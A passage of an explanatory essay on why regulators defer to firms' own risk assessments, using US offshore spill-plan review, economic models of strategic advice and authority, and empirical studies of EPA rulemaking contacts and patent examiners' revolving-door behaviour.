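# Regulators that rely on industry risk assessments: why they defer and what follows

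## What it means for a regulator to rely on a firm's own risk assessment

Regulators in many industries judge a hazard mainly from estimates, plans, models and audits that the regulated firm supplies. The practice is common in offshore drilling, aviation, banking and chemicals, and it now shapes the rules for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A risk assessment here is an estimate of what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Belzer (2012), in *Risk Assessment, Safety Assessment, and the Estimation of Regulatory Benefits*, distinguishes this from risk management, which is deciding what, if anything, to do about the risk. Formally, the firm assesses the risk and the regulator manages it, but whoever makes the estimate also chooses assumptions, and some of those are hidden policy choices. Belzer was criticizing government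 agencies' own assessments, but a firm's assessment can hide such choices just as easily.

### One estimate, from the well to the approval letter

Offshore oil drilling in the United States is a good example of this because two federal agencies have published how they handle the same number, the worst case discharge. For an exploratory well, this is the volume of oil that could escape in a day if the operator lost control. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) examines the number when a company submits a plan to explore or develop a field. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) examines the company's oil spill response plan, which must be adequate for a discharge of that size. The response plan is a contingency plan, a written account of how the firm would respond to an accident, which it submits for approval.

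Federal rules set the type of scenario. Under the eCFR's *Related Requirements for Outer Continental Shelf Facilities*, the operator of an exploratory well must assume an uncontrolled blowout and discuss how it would respond to 30 days of flow. The company makes many of the choices within that scenario. In *NTL No. 2015-N01 Frequently Asked Questions*, BOEM asks for the proposed well that the company expects to hold the most liquid hydrocarbons. That well's reservoir is often still unknown, so the company picks "analog" reservoirs in the area as stand-ins and explains the choice. BOEM sets some other assumptions itself. The model must have no drill pipe in the hole to slow the flow and no blowout preventer (the stack of valves meant to seal the well) on top.

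BOEM's "worst case," however, is the flow from a successful discovery, roughly the best drilling result the company could expect at the site, and not the flow from combining the extreme value of every variable. Here the agency itself made the kind of policy choice Belzer had in mind.

The company then supplies the data and runs the model. It submits maps of each oil-bearing sand, a seismic section through the well site, the casing design and screenshots of the input panels of its flow software. BOEM runs the estimate again. BOEM's *Worst Case Discharge Determination* says the agency's geoscientists and engineers "independently verify" the volume, the assumptions and the analogs. They can do this largely because operators must give the government the data from the wells they drill, so BOEM holds information that the company may never have seen. Grant Burgess, then head of the agency's reserves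 section, wrote in his slides for an operators' workshop, *Worst Case Discharge (WCD)* (2017), that the operator determines the figure and BOEM verifies it by independent analysis. He also noted that plans from before the 2010 Macondo blowout (the Deepwater Horizon disaster) held only limited information on the worst case.

If the company's figure is lower than BOEM's, the agency notifies the company and lists the parameters behind the gap, such as sand thickness or permeability. The company can send more information, ask for a meeting or accept BOEM's figure. BOEM's guidance describes no such notice for a figure that is too high, which makes sense if the aim is to have enough equipment ready. BOEM concedes that, as a side effect, a company's total can be adequate while its inputs are far off, because the errors cancel out.

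The volume also feeds into the response plan, where the company has to show that it could contain and recover the oil. For recovery equipment the rule prescribes the arithmetic:

effective daily recovery capacity = manufacturer's rated hourly throughput × 24 × 0.20

A skimmer (a machine that lifts oil off water) rated at 1,000 barrels an hour therefore counts for 4,800 barrels a day. The 20 percent factor allows for darkness, waves, temperature and thick or emulsified oil. A company can claim a different factor if it has evidence from tests or real spills. BSEE can demand a performance test when a claimed capacity conflicts with other data it holds, but under the eCFR text the company is responsible for the testing and for the accuracy of what it submits.

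BSEE's *Oil Spill Preparedness Division Manual* (2015) divides the review of an operator's plan into three phases. The reviewer checks that the plan is complete in Phase I, compares it with each requirement in the regulation in Phase II, and considers in Phase III whether the operator could actually respond "to the maximum extent practicable". The division manages hundreds of plans, many of them over 500 pages long. Reviewers verify the worst-case calculation on a worksheet and consider whether the operator's assumptions are realistic. Because the plan belongs to the operator, BSEE also instructs reviewers not to provide "independent solutions, alternate analysis" or information that the operator should develop itself. Reviewers can doubt a number, but they give the operator a list of errors rather than a rival estimate.

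BSEE tells its staff that by approving a plan, they are telling the American public that the operator has demonstrated its ability to respond to a worst case discharge. Legally, approval means less. In the Ninth Circuit case *Alaska Wilderness League v. Jewell* (2015), environmental groups challenged BSEE's approval of two Shell spill plans. The panel found that BSEE had reasonably concluded that it must approve any plan that meets the requirements of the Clean Water Act. Because approval was not discretionary, BSEE did not first have to prepare an environmental impact statement or consult other agencies about endangered species. The plaintiffs also argued that Shell had assumed it could recover almost 100 percent of the oil, which they said was impossible. According to Justia's summary of the case, that claim failed because the record did not show that Shell had made this assumption.

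A dissent from the Ninth Circuit's later refusal to rehear the case objected that the majority's reading leaves the agency no discretion over whether a plan is adequate. *Alaska Wilderness League v. Jewell*, a University of Montana case note, points out that the majority relied on *Chevron* deference, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024 but did not reopen the earlier decisions that rested on it.

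Once BSEE approves a plan, the plan stays approved until BSEE rescinds the approval, even while the agency considers the plan out of compliance. Reviewers can send a list of errors with the approval letter, as long as none is a "significant inadequacy". According to the copy of the rule at CustomsMobile, a company can also operate a facility for up to two years without an approved plan. During that time, it can rely on its own written certification that it is able to respond.

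### Complete or correct

A completeness review checks whether every required item is in the file, while a substantive review checks whether the contents are right. BSEE's Phase I is a completeness review, and BOEM's second run of the discharge model is a substantive one. Phase II can be either, because the operator has to state something to meet some requirements and be able to do something to meet others.

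Outsiders can easily confuse a regulator's acknowledgment of a firm's filing with a review of its contents. Operators must review their own response plans at least every two years, and an operator satisfies that rule by writing to BSEE that it has reviewed the whole plan and changed nothing. BSEE's model reply confirms that the submission "is in compliance". Anyone who saw only that reply could take it for a judgment of the plan's quality, but it confirms only that BSEE received the operator's letter. BSEE staff must review the plan itself within 30 days, and they record that review separately.

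A regulator can also review one number in an assessment substantively without doing the same for the next. Government engineers recalculate the volume of oil. The share of that oil the company could collect is subject to a fixed discount, exercises that the company mostly runs itself, and occasional unannounced drills that BSEE starts.

### Five arrangements

The approved contingency plan is one of five arrangements through which a firm's own assessment reaches a regulator.

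- Approved contingency plans: the firm writes down how it would handle an accident and the regulator approves the document, as US regulators did with BP's spill plan for the Gulf of Mexico before 2010.
- Delegated certification: the firm's own staff carry out checks on the regulator's behalf, as Boeing employees have done for the Federal Aviation Administration.
- Internal models: the output of a firm's own statistical model sets the requirement that the firm must meet, as when a large bank calculates how much capital it has to hold.
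- Firm-supplied studies: the firm runs or commissions the tests from which the regulator judges a product, as pesticide makers do with toxicity studies.
- Firm-paid auditors: an outside body checks the firm against a standard and the firm pays it, as factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have done with pollution auditors.

These forms of reliance leave the regulator in rather different positions. A sceptical official can scrutinise a plan or a study, but under delegation may see only the result of the check. The incentives differ too, since a bank with an internal model gains directly from a low risk estimate, whereas an auditor gains from keeping the client. The risk reports that AI developers write about their own models combine elements of a study and a plan.

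Independent analysis differs from all five. It is an estimate by people whom the firm neither chose nor pays, using data or methods they can check themselves. BOEM's second run of the discharge model comes close to this, because BOEM's engineers work for the government and can compare the well with other operators' wells. But they still start from the company's drawings for the design of the well itself.

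### Dependence, deference and capture

People tend to confuse dependence, deference and regulatory capture after something has gone wrong. A regulator is dependent when it cannot produce its own estimate of a risk and must use the firm's. It defers when it adopts the firm's estimate without testing it, whether or not it could have tested it. It is captured when it persistently serves the regulated industry's interests over the public's.

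An agency may defer to a firm's risk assessment without depending on it, for example when it has good modellers but many applications to review. An agency with no modellers depends on the firm's assessment, but it can still refuse an application, ask for more evidence, or reduce every claim by a fixed margin. The 20 percent factor applied to a skimmer manufacturer's rating works roughly this way. An agency can defer or be dependent even if nobody there favours the industry.

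Capture is the hardest of the three to establish. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) reserve the word for regulation that is repeatedly directed away from the public interest and toward the industry's "by the intent and action of the industry itself". They say anyone alleging capture should offer a falsifiable model of the public interest, show that policy shifted away from it, and provide evidence that the industry sought the shift and plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. The fact that an industry benefits from a rule is weak evidence of capture, because drift, error, coincidence or good regulation can have the same result.

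In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the new Interstate Commerce Commission, predicting that the commission would come round to the railroads' view. The letter shows only what Olney expected, but scholars have quoted it ever since as evidence of regulatory capture.

Carpenter and Moss admit that requiring intent may make them miss real cases of capture, but they think over-diagnosis is the more common mistake. They also treat capture as a matter of degree. They call it weak when the public is still better off than it would be with no regulation, and strong when the public would be better off if the government abolished the regulation or replaced it entirely.

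Whether this reliance serves the public interest depends a good deal on how one defines that interest. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests that one way is to look at the statutes Congress has passed. By that measure, an agency is doing its job when it approves a thin spill plan because the statute requires it to approve every conforming plan. The complaint then belongs with Congress, though industry may have helped shape the statute.

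### Compared with what, and at what cost

Some reliance on the firm is unavoidable, and a fair amount of it is sensible. An offshore operator designed its well and may hold reprocessed seismic data that the government lacks. It will also have to carry out the response plan, and if officials wrote that plan, nobody at the company would have needed to think it through. Many laws place the burden of proof on the applicant for reasons like these. An offshore operator's plan must demonstrate that the operator can respond quickly and effectively, and a drug maker must show US regulators that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. If the government did this work instead, the public would pay for it and applicants would have less reason to find out whether their plans or drugs meet the standard.

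So it is hard to judge a regulator's reliance on a firm's numbers without knowing what the alternative was and what it would have required. The alternative might be the regulator's own model, an auditor it assigns, a blunt rule that ignores the firm's estimate, or no review at all. All but the last take money or time, and an agency's own estimate can be wrong too. A firm's figure that is off by half may still be quite good compared with what an understaffed office would have produced by the same deadline.

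Several kinds of study bear on the question, each with different uses. Theorists work out when a regulator would choose to defer and what should follow. Researchers test those predictions against administrative records of staffing, consultations and careers. Accident inquiries reconstruct single cases from internal evidence. Other researchers compare regulators' assessments with firms' submissions to see how much the regulators took from them. Natural experiments, in which a rule changed for some firms but not others, and field experiments, in which researchers assign the arrangement at random, provide better evidence of cause and effect. Researchers can also measure the hazard directly and compare the result with what the firm reported.

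Accident inquiries are the most vivid evidence about deference and the easiest to read too much into, because investigators study only cases that went wrong. Suppose a regulator approved 400 plans without testing them, and one proved worthless when a well blew out. The failure rate is the number of bad plans divided by 400, but the inquiry would examine only that one plan in detail. It would not establish whether the other 399 were sound or just as bad but lucky. It also could not show that deference made the difference, because the regulator deferred on the other 399 plans too.

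A study can build the selection into its definition of its subject. Black, in *Learning from Regulatory Disasters*, defines hers as catastrophes caused at least partly by flaws in the regulatory system or by its unforeseen consequences. That is a reasonable way to choose cases for lessons, but anyone who counts regulatory failures among cases chosen this way will find them every time. Carrigan (2014), in *Captured by Disaster*, describes something similar after the Deepwater Horizon spill, which put roughly 4.9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf. Most commentators asked why the industry had captured the Minerals Management Service, the predecessor of BOEM and BSEE. Fewer seriously considered how far it had done so, or how much that explained the spill. An inquiry can often trace a wrong number from the person who wrote it to the person who accepted it better than any other kind of study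 can.

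## Theories of why regulators defer

An agency may adopt a firm's estimate without testing it because its staff lack time, cannot follow the estimate, or want to please the industry. It may also do so because that is its best option. Economists have developed this last explanation in the most detail, and it gives an idea of how much deference to expect from a regulator that cares only about the public.

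### Advice from a firm that knows more

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an expert who knows something a decision-maker needs to know but wants a somewhat different decision. The expert sends a message, and the decision-maker acts on it. Economists call this cheap talk because the expert can send any message without penalty and gives no proof that it is true.

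Suppose that the true risk of a project lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The firm knows the value and the regulator does not. The regulator wants to set a level of precaution equal to the true risk. The firm has to pay for the precautions, so it wants a level that is lower by an amount b. Each side loses the square of the distance between the actual decision and the one it wanted:

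regulator's loss = (decision − true risk)²

firm's loss = (decision − (true risk − b))²

If the regulator knows b, it might seem that it could simply take the firm's figure and add b back. But the firm would expect this and understate the risk by more, the regulator would then add more, and the figure would soon mean nothing. Crawford and Sobel showed that some information survives. In equilibrium, the firm in effect reports only which interval the truth lies in. (Their proof contained some incorrect statements, which Kono and Kandori (2021) repaired in a *Corrigendum*, but the theorem stands.)

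At b = 0.05, the most informative equilibrium has three intervals: 0 to 0.53, 0.53 to 0.87, and 0.87 to 1. At each boundary, a firm is indifferent between the messages for the intervals on either side, which makes each interval 4b shorter than the one below it. The firm can therefore convey only "low", "medium" or "high" risk. "Low" covers more than half the scale because firms with riskier projects would most like to send it. "High" goes against the firm's interest, so the regulator can infer the risk more precisely from it.

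The regulator's best response is to choose the midpoint of the interval. Its expected loss is then the sum of the cubed interval lengths divided by 12, which is about 0.016 here. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) derives this formula in order to use the same model to test honesty in language models. A regulator that ignored the firm would always choose 0.5 and have an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. One that let the firm decide would be off by exactly b every time, for a loss of b².

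| What the regulator does | Loss at b = 0.05 | Loss at b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Defers fully to the firm | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| Interprets the firm's messages | 0.016 | 0.083 |
| Ignores the firm | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Learns the truth itself | 0 | 0 |

Once b reaches 0.25, the firm's messages carry no information, so the second and third rows are the same at b = 0.3. Full deference is still better than ignoring the firm until b reaches about 0.29.

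Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compared listening to an expert with handing the expert the decision, and found that handing it over is better as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. If the regulator already knew which half of the scale the risk was in, its expected loss from ignoring the firm would be only about 0.021, and deference would stop being worthwhile once the conflict of interest, b, reached about 0.14. An agency with long experience of a technology should therefore defer less than a new one, even if the firms are equally self-interested.

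Deferring to the firm does better than interpreting its messages because the firm then uses everything it knows, and the resulting decision is off by only a fixed amount, b. That error makes the regulator too lax every time, whereas a regulator that interprets messages is sometimes too strict and sometimes too lax but gets the level right on average.

Mistrust also hurts the firm. At b = 0.05, it loses about 0.018 when the regulator has to interpret its messages, but would lose only 0.0025 if it could commit to telling the truth. Even a self-interested firm may therefore welcome a check that makes its claims credible.

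### Where the simple comparison breaks down

Dessein's comparison assumes that the regulator gives up the decision. An agency that approves plans can still refuse them, and Dessein found that keeping a veto typically leaves the decision-maker worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. On this view, a statute that obliges an agency to approve every conforming plan might be useful because it stops the agency from second-guessing the firm, but this defence would be weak where the conflict is large.

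Models in which the regulator chooses a level also fit plan approval rather loosely, because the answer there is yes or no. *Accept or Reject* covers that case. In its model, a firm gets some bad plans approved by pooling them with enough good ones that the regulator still does best to accept them all. Suppose that approving a good plan is worth 1 to the regulator and approving a bad one is worth −4. The regulator will approve the whole pool as long as fewer than one plan in five is bad. When the regulator has no information of its own, listening to the firm and delegating to it produce the same outcome in this model, and a more biased firm gets more bad plans accepted.

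A firm also decides what to find out, because it chooses which tests to run and which accidents to model. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* therefore seems closer to real risk assessment than a model in which the firm simply knows the risk. In the paper, an expert who will make the decision himself learns only which action is best for him. An expert who has to persuade somebody else may gather information that is equally useful to both, because the listener discounts advice based on anything narrower. The listener can then do better by keeping the decision than by delegating it.

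Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) studied a neutral mediator who hears the expert's report and recommends an action. They found that the best mediator filters the information and adds noise to it. The formula for this result in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) gives a loss of 0.0158 at b = 0.05, which is hardly any improvement on direct talk. At b = 0.3 the loss is 0.07, which is better than deferring to the firm or ignoring it but still far from zero. This mediator relies only on what the firm reports, unlike an auditor who measures something.

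### What an investigation is worth

A perfect investigation reduces the regulator's loss to zero, so it is worth whatever the regulator would have lost without it. At b = 0.05, the regulator would have deferred, and the investigation saves it 0.0025. If the law bars it from deferring at that same b and it has to interpret the firm's messages instead, the investigation saves 0.016. At b = 0.3, the best alternative is to ignore the firm, and the investigation saves 0.083, 33 times as much as when the regulator could defer at b = 0.05.

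Real investigations produce imperfect estimates. If the agency's estimate is right on average but has a standard error of s, the expected loss from using it is s². At b = 0.05, the estimate beats full deference only if its standard error is below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, which an understaffed office may not achieve. At b = 0.3, a fairly crude estimate with a standard error of 0.2 has an expected loss of 0.04, less than half that of any option available without a mediator or an investigation.

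All of this assumes that the regulator knows b. If it believes b is 0.05 when it is really 0.3, it will defer and lose 0.09, which is more than it would have lost by ignoring the firm. It cannot discover this mistake from the firm's reports alone, and has to compare at least some of them with an independent measurement or with what later happened. So the case for deference when interests are close depends on somebody having checked that they are close, and an agency that has always deferred may not have the staff to check.

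### Random checks

An agency does not have to investigate every file to get honest reports. If it picks files at random and punishes firms whose reports prove false, a firm that cares only about its own payoff will report truthfully when

chance of detection × penalty > gain from misreporting

If the regulator in the worked example accepts the reported risk as true, an honest firm loses b² from the resulting decision. A firm that understates the risk by b gets the decision it wants, so it gains b² by misreporting. If the agency checks one file in ten and always finds the true risk in the files it checks, the penalty needed to deter misreporting must exceed 0.025 at b = 0.05 and 0.9 at b = 0.3.

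The agency then gets truthful reports on the nine files it does not investigate as well as on the one it does. At b = 0.3, that is worth 0.083 per file, for about a tenth of the cost of investigating every file. This is a large part of the theoretical case for giving an agency some independent capacity, even if it could never redo all of its firms' work.

The condition is hard to meet. No firm can pay a penalty larger than its assets, and the gain from a low risk estimate can be very large. Officials also need to distinguish false reports from honest mistakes, or they will either punish careful firms or let any firm excuse a false report as a mistake. If the checks work, inspectors will find nothing for years, and a legislature looking for savings may conclude that the checks are pointless. When disasters are rare, nobody can use the outcome to verify a claimed one-in-a-million chance, so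 inspectors have to test the data and assumptions behind the figure.

How much a regulator can check depends on what the firm submits. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* notes that most theorists assume either verifiable information, which a firm can withhold but not falsify, or cheap talk, which it can falsify freely. The paper instead attaches a cost to lying. Most submissions to regulators mix verifiable information and cheap talk. A measured rock thickness is close to the first, whereas a forecast of how well a crew would perform in a storm is close to the second.

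### The right to decide and the power to decide

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. The paper is mainly about bosses and subordinates, but the distinction fits regulators well. An agency has the formal authority to reject a firm's risk assessment, but if it knows too little to use that authority, the firm has the real authority.

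In their model the boss and the subordinate each choose how much effort to spend on learning which projects are good. An uninformed boss approves the subordinate's proposal, since she might pick something worse herself. She keeps investigating until the cost of a little more effort equals

(1 − αe) × B

where B is what her best project is worth to her, e is the chance that the subordinate has found out which projects are good, and α is the share of B that she can expect from the subordinate's favourite. If e is 0.9 and α is 0.8, the extra effort is worth 0.28B. If α falls to 0.3, it is worth 0.73B. The boss therefore investigates less when her subordinates are competent and want roughly what she wants, and more when she distrusts them or has more at stake.

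Workload and deadlines make approval without scrutiny more likely. A boss with many subordinates has less attention for each, and Aghion and Tirole conclude that she "involuntarily endorses many suboptimal projects". When a decision is urgent, she investigates only briefly, and she may approve at once if she trusts the subordinate enough. They add that a subordinate might want to delay submitting a project the boss would dislike, though the boss might learn to treat lateness as a warning sign.

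Aghion and Tirole's most interesting point for regulation is that scrutiny can discourage a subordinate from finding things out, because he expects the boss to overrule him. They show that the best-run organization is somewhat overloaded, because an overloaded boss cannot interfere much. They contrast this with monitoring models, in which both parties know in advance what counts as wrong, such as embezzling or cheating on taxes, and more checking always improves behaviour.

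Risk assessment involves both reporting known test results and looking for hazards that nobody has thought of. More checks should help keep the reporting honest. The search takes initiative, though, and a firm might put less into it if it expects officials to override its conclusions. I would be cautious about applying the argument for overload to agencies, because a company's owner chooses how many people to supervise and bears the loss when a project goes wrong, while a legislature sets an agency's workload and other people bear most of the loss from an accident.

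Formal authority also affects what information a firm hands over. When their interests diverge enough, a subordinate does better to withhold information that would make it easier for his boss to investigate, because she would use it to overrule him. An agency with the power to refuse may therefore get the least information from the firms it most needs to examine.

### Interest, complexity and paper

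George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, whereas the theories above assume that the regulator wants what the public wants. A few firms each have a lot at stake in a rule, so they organize and offer politicians votes and money. Millions of people each have only a little at stake, and most of them do not notice.

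Luigi Zingales, in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book on capture, describes the pressures on officials. The firms they regulate are often the main audience for their work, because taxpayers have little reason to follow it. Officials' skills are specific to the industry, which also offers many of the best jobs open to them. An official can respond to these pressures without taking a bribe or breaking any rule.

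In the worked example, a fully captured regulator wants what the firm wants, so it loses nothing by deferring, whatever the value of b, and gains nothing by doing its own investigation. The public still loses b². Overloaded officials are different because they would use a better estimate if somebody gave them one.

Other theorists think regulators can end up serving an industry simply because they need its expertise. In *Complexity, capacity, and capture*, another chapter in the same book, Nolan McCarty argues that when a subject is complex and an agency has little capacity, officials learn about it largely from the firms, and their decisions tilt toward the industry. A ProMarket opinion piece concludes that simpler rules would leave special interests with less influence. The fixed 20 percent factor for oil skimmers is such a rule, because officials can apply it without a company's help.

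Hendrik Hakenes and Isabel Schnabel's *Regulatory Capture by Sophistication* (2014) adds another reason supervisors defer, which is concern for their reputations. In its model of banking, a supervisor who cannot follow a bank's sophisticated argument may accept it because objecting would reveal that he did not understand it. This can happen even if he neither likes the bank nor wants a job there.

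Wendy Wagner describes agencies overwhelmed by information rather than short of it. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), she argues that US administrative law obliges agencies to consider whatever outsiders submit but gives them little reason to be brief. Well-funded firms can send long technical comments, and agencies have to work through them to protect their rules in court. Public-interest groups cannot keep up and drop out, so the agency is left with thousands of pages, nearly all from industry. More disclosure could make this worse, unless the agency also gets help sorting what it receives.

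### How readily to diagnose capture

After the Deepwater Horizon spill, the columnist Gerald O'Driscoll wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that the Minerals Management Service had "operated as a rubber stamp for BP" and called it a striking example of capture. Carpenter and Moss quote him in the introduction to their book, in which they warn against diagnosing capture too quickly. Aghion and Tirole's model supports the warning, because in it an uninformed boss also rubber-stamps her subordinate's proposals, even though she has no wish to help the subordinate at her own expense.

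Shapiro (2012), in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, argues that people should presume capture when an agency consistently adopts the health, safety and environmental policies that regulated firms propose. He agrees that an agency may adopt a policy that industry favours without ignoring the public interest. His disagreement with Carpenter and Moss is partly about the burden of proof. They would make the accuser show that industry intended and caused the shift in policy, while Shapiro would make the agency explain its record.

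Shapiro's presumption may be a good reason to open an investigation, since outsiders can rarely see intent, but it is a weak basis for choosing a remedy. Banning officials from taking industry jobs would do little to help an honest but overwhelmed agency, and a larger budget is unlikely to help much if an agency's leaders want to please the industry. The conclusion to Carpenter and Moss's book lists some measures that might help with several of these problems, including a diverse pool of independent experts and "devil's advocates" inside agencies.

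### The case for letting firms assess themselves

Some scholars recommend relying on firms to improve regulation. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed "enforced self-regulation", in which each firm writes its own rules, the agency approves them or sends them back, and the approved rules become legally binding on that firm. The firm's compliance staff do most of the inspecting, while the agency checks that those staff are independent and punishes firms that break their own rules. These rules can fit an unusual plant and change when the technology does. Managers may also take them more seriously than rules written by officials who have never seen the plant.

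Cary Coglianese and David Lazer argue in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) that management-based regulation, which requires firms to plan instead of telling them what to install or what results to achieve, is most useful when firms differ a lot and their results are hard to measure. If firms are much alike, a government can prescribe a technology, and if results are easy to measure, it can set a standard and let firms choose the method. Safety from catastrophic accidents is hard to measure because a plant can go decades without one and still be dangerous.

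These arguments are strongest where the alternative is a uniform rule that suits nobody. Making firms analyse their hazards may also produce information that would not otherwise exist, a benefit the simple advice model omits because it assumes the firm already knows the risk. But neither proposal removes the conflict of interest. A firm can write weak rules or fill in a planning document without changing how it works, and the agency needs enough expertise to notice. Ayres and Braithwaite's scheme requires enforcement, so it does not support the case for an agency that approves plans and never looks at them again.

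### What would distinguish the explanations

All of these theories can explain why an agency approves nearly everything it receives, but they make different predictions about where deference is most common and what would reduce it.

| Explanation | Where deference should be common | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Deferring is the best choice | The firm and the public want similar things, and the agency knows little | A larger conflict of interest, or more experience at the agency |
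| Overload | Reviewers have many files or short deadlines | More staff or more time |
| Interest | Officials expect industry jobs, or the industry has political influence | Changes to careers and lobbying |
| Complexity | Only specialists can follow the assessment | Simpler rules or independent experts |
| Too much information | Files are very long and few outsiders comment | Limits on submissions, or help with sorting them |

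Researchers can test several of these predictions using records of staffing, consultations and careers. For example, adding staff should reduce deference if overload is the cause, but should make little difference if officials are serving the industry.

Cases in which the agency already had a better estimate are especially useful for distinguishing overload from capture. An overloaded official who has a reliable independent estimate would probably use it, whereas a captured one would still prefer the firm's. Investigators can sometimes learn from emails and drafts what officials knew. If officials had nothing to compare with the firm's figure, the case is consistent with nearly every theory in the table.

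Errors in firms' own estimates can also help distinguish honest mistakes from strategic ones. Honest mistakes should fall on both sides of the truth, while strategic errors should favour the firm, and by more when it has more to gain. Banks that calculate their own capital requirements allow a fairly direct test. If random checks work as the theory suggests, raising the chance of a check should also make reports more accurate, including those that nobody checks.

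How often an agency overrules firms is a limited measure of its real authority. Aghion and Tirole point out that subordinates hold back proposals they know will be rejected. An agency that rejects nothing may have no real authority, or firms may know its standards so well that they never submit a plan that would fail.

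## Staffing, consultation and career records that test the theories

Agencies keep records of who contacted them, how they decided and where their staff went next. Researchers have used these records to test whether officials defer to industry because they need its information, want to work in it later or lack time. Few of the officials studied review hazard assessments, so the results apply to reviewers of spill plans only by analogy.

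### Who talks to the agency

*Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) provides the most detailed count of contacts with a regulator. It examined 90 rules that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued between 1994 and 2009 to limit toxic air pollution from different industries. Law students used each rule's docket, EPA's log of letters, calls, meetings and comments, to record who contacted the agency and when. They also coded each significant change between the proposed and final versions as weakening or strengthening the rule.

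Before it published a proposal, EPA had on average 84 informal contacts with industry, nine with state regulators and 0.7 with public-interest groups. Wagner and colleagues report a ratio of 170 or more industry contacts for each public-interest contact, but their own averages give 120. EPA's formal requests for information led to another 86 written exchanges with industry per rule. During the comment period, industry sent 81 percent of the comments and commented on every rule, while public-interest groups sent 4 percent and commented on fewer than half of the rules.

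EPA sought much of this contact itself. The Clean Air Act requires limits for existing plants to be at least as strict as the average that the best-performing 12 percent achieve, and EPA can hardly calculate that without data from the plants. Even in the informal correspondence, EPA initiated contact more than a third of the time. Wagner and colleagues quote an EPA official from Coglianese's earlier interviews, who said that the agency brings firms in early because otherwise "we don't fully understand what the hell we are regulating". EPA depends on firms for information, but firms also use the access to lobby. A corporate official described sending EPA a 300-page draft regulation and preamble, full of technical data, before the agency had really started work.

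Commenters raised an average of 22 significant issues per rule, and EPA made changes in response to 13 of them. Of the significant changes, 83 percent weakened the rule. EPA rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one. Rules with more industry comments also had more weakening changes (a correlation of 0.56).

These figures are less reliable than the contact counts. The coders could not reliably tell a large change from a small one, and they often disagreed about how to classify a change. Their reliability score for changes that favoured public-interest groups was only 0.36, against the researchers' target of about 0.75. The number of weakening changes also rose with the number of comments from public-interest groups, perhaps because a contested rule attracts more comments and more changes of every kind. The law may also favour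 weakening changes, since an agency may have to start another comment round if it adds something new after the comment period, but usually not if it deletes a requirement.

Industry was often in touch with EPA before the agency had written a first draft of its proposal, so nobody can compare the proposal with what EPA would have written by itself. A docket is good evidence of who spoke to the agency, but it cannot establish whether the agency would have decided differently without hearing from them.

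The dockets are more useful for choosing between explanations. If political favour were the main cause, the pattern should have changed with the president, but Wagner and colleagues found few significant differences between the Clinton and George W. Bush administrations. If anything, Clinton's EPA was more inclined to weaken rules after industry comments. The results better fit Wagner's theory that technical detail excludes anyone without the resources to read it. Major newspapers covered only 12 of the 90 rules individually. Public-interest groups averaged almost ten comments on each of those 12 and between one and two on each of the others. Most of the coverage came after the comment period had closed, so the groups were not simply responding to it.

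States provided some counterweight to industry. In a sample of 35 rules, states that took a clear position mostly argued for more protection, although they often disagreed with one another. Air toxics rules may also be unusually lopsided. Wagner and colleagues cite an earlier study by Yackee and Yackee of 40 less prominent rules from four agencies, in which business sent 57 percent of the comments and public-interest groups 6 percent.

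### Officials who may want a job in the industry

If officials defer to please future employers, those who later move to industry should have been more lenient towards it while in office. But officials might instead work harder and enforce more strictly to show employers how good they are. Economists have tested both ideas by tracking the careers of people who move between government and the private sector, known as the "revolving door".

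Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) studied about a million US patent applications in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*. Patent examination resembles plan review, though it does not involve assessing hazards. In both, a firm submits a document and an official decides whether it meets the legal standard. Law firms file most patent applications for inventors and hire many former examiners. The patent office assigns applications roughly at random within each specialist unit, so examiners cannot easily choose the strong applications from a firm they like.

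The office granted 63 percent of applications overall. Examiners who later left for a law firm were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points more likely to grant an application from the firm that hired them than one from another firm. The lower estimate comes from comparing each examiner's decisions with one another and adjusting for how often each firm's applications succeed.

A patent examiner might approve a firm's applications and later work there simply because they think highly of it, so Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at firms that the examiner might have joined but did not. Examiners were also about 5 percentage points more likely to grant applications from other firms in the same ZIP code as their future employer. They favoured firms near their old university too, while examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such pattern. The favouritism was stronger in years when firms were hiring.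 Patents that examiners granted to their future employers later received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations, which suggests that the examiners had let weaker applications through.

Citations are at least a rough measure of whether the decisions were worse, which few studies of deference can assess. But the total effect on the patent system was probably small, because examiners who later became practitioners handled only 7 percent of applications, and most of those would have come from firms that never hired them. Tabakovic and Wollmann also stress that their results do not imply explicit deals.

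The best-known contrary evidence comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US securities law. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31 percent left for private law firms. The researchers measured how aggressive each lawyer had been by the damages collected, whether criminal proceedings ran alongside the civil case, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive. They did not use wins and losses because 93 percent of the cases settled.

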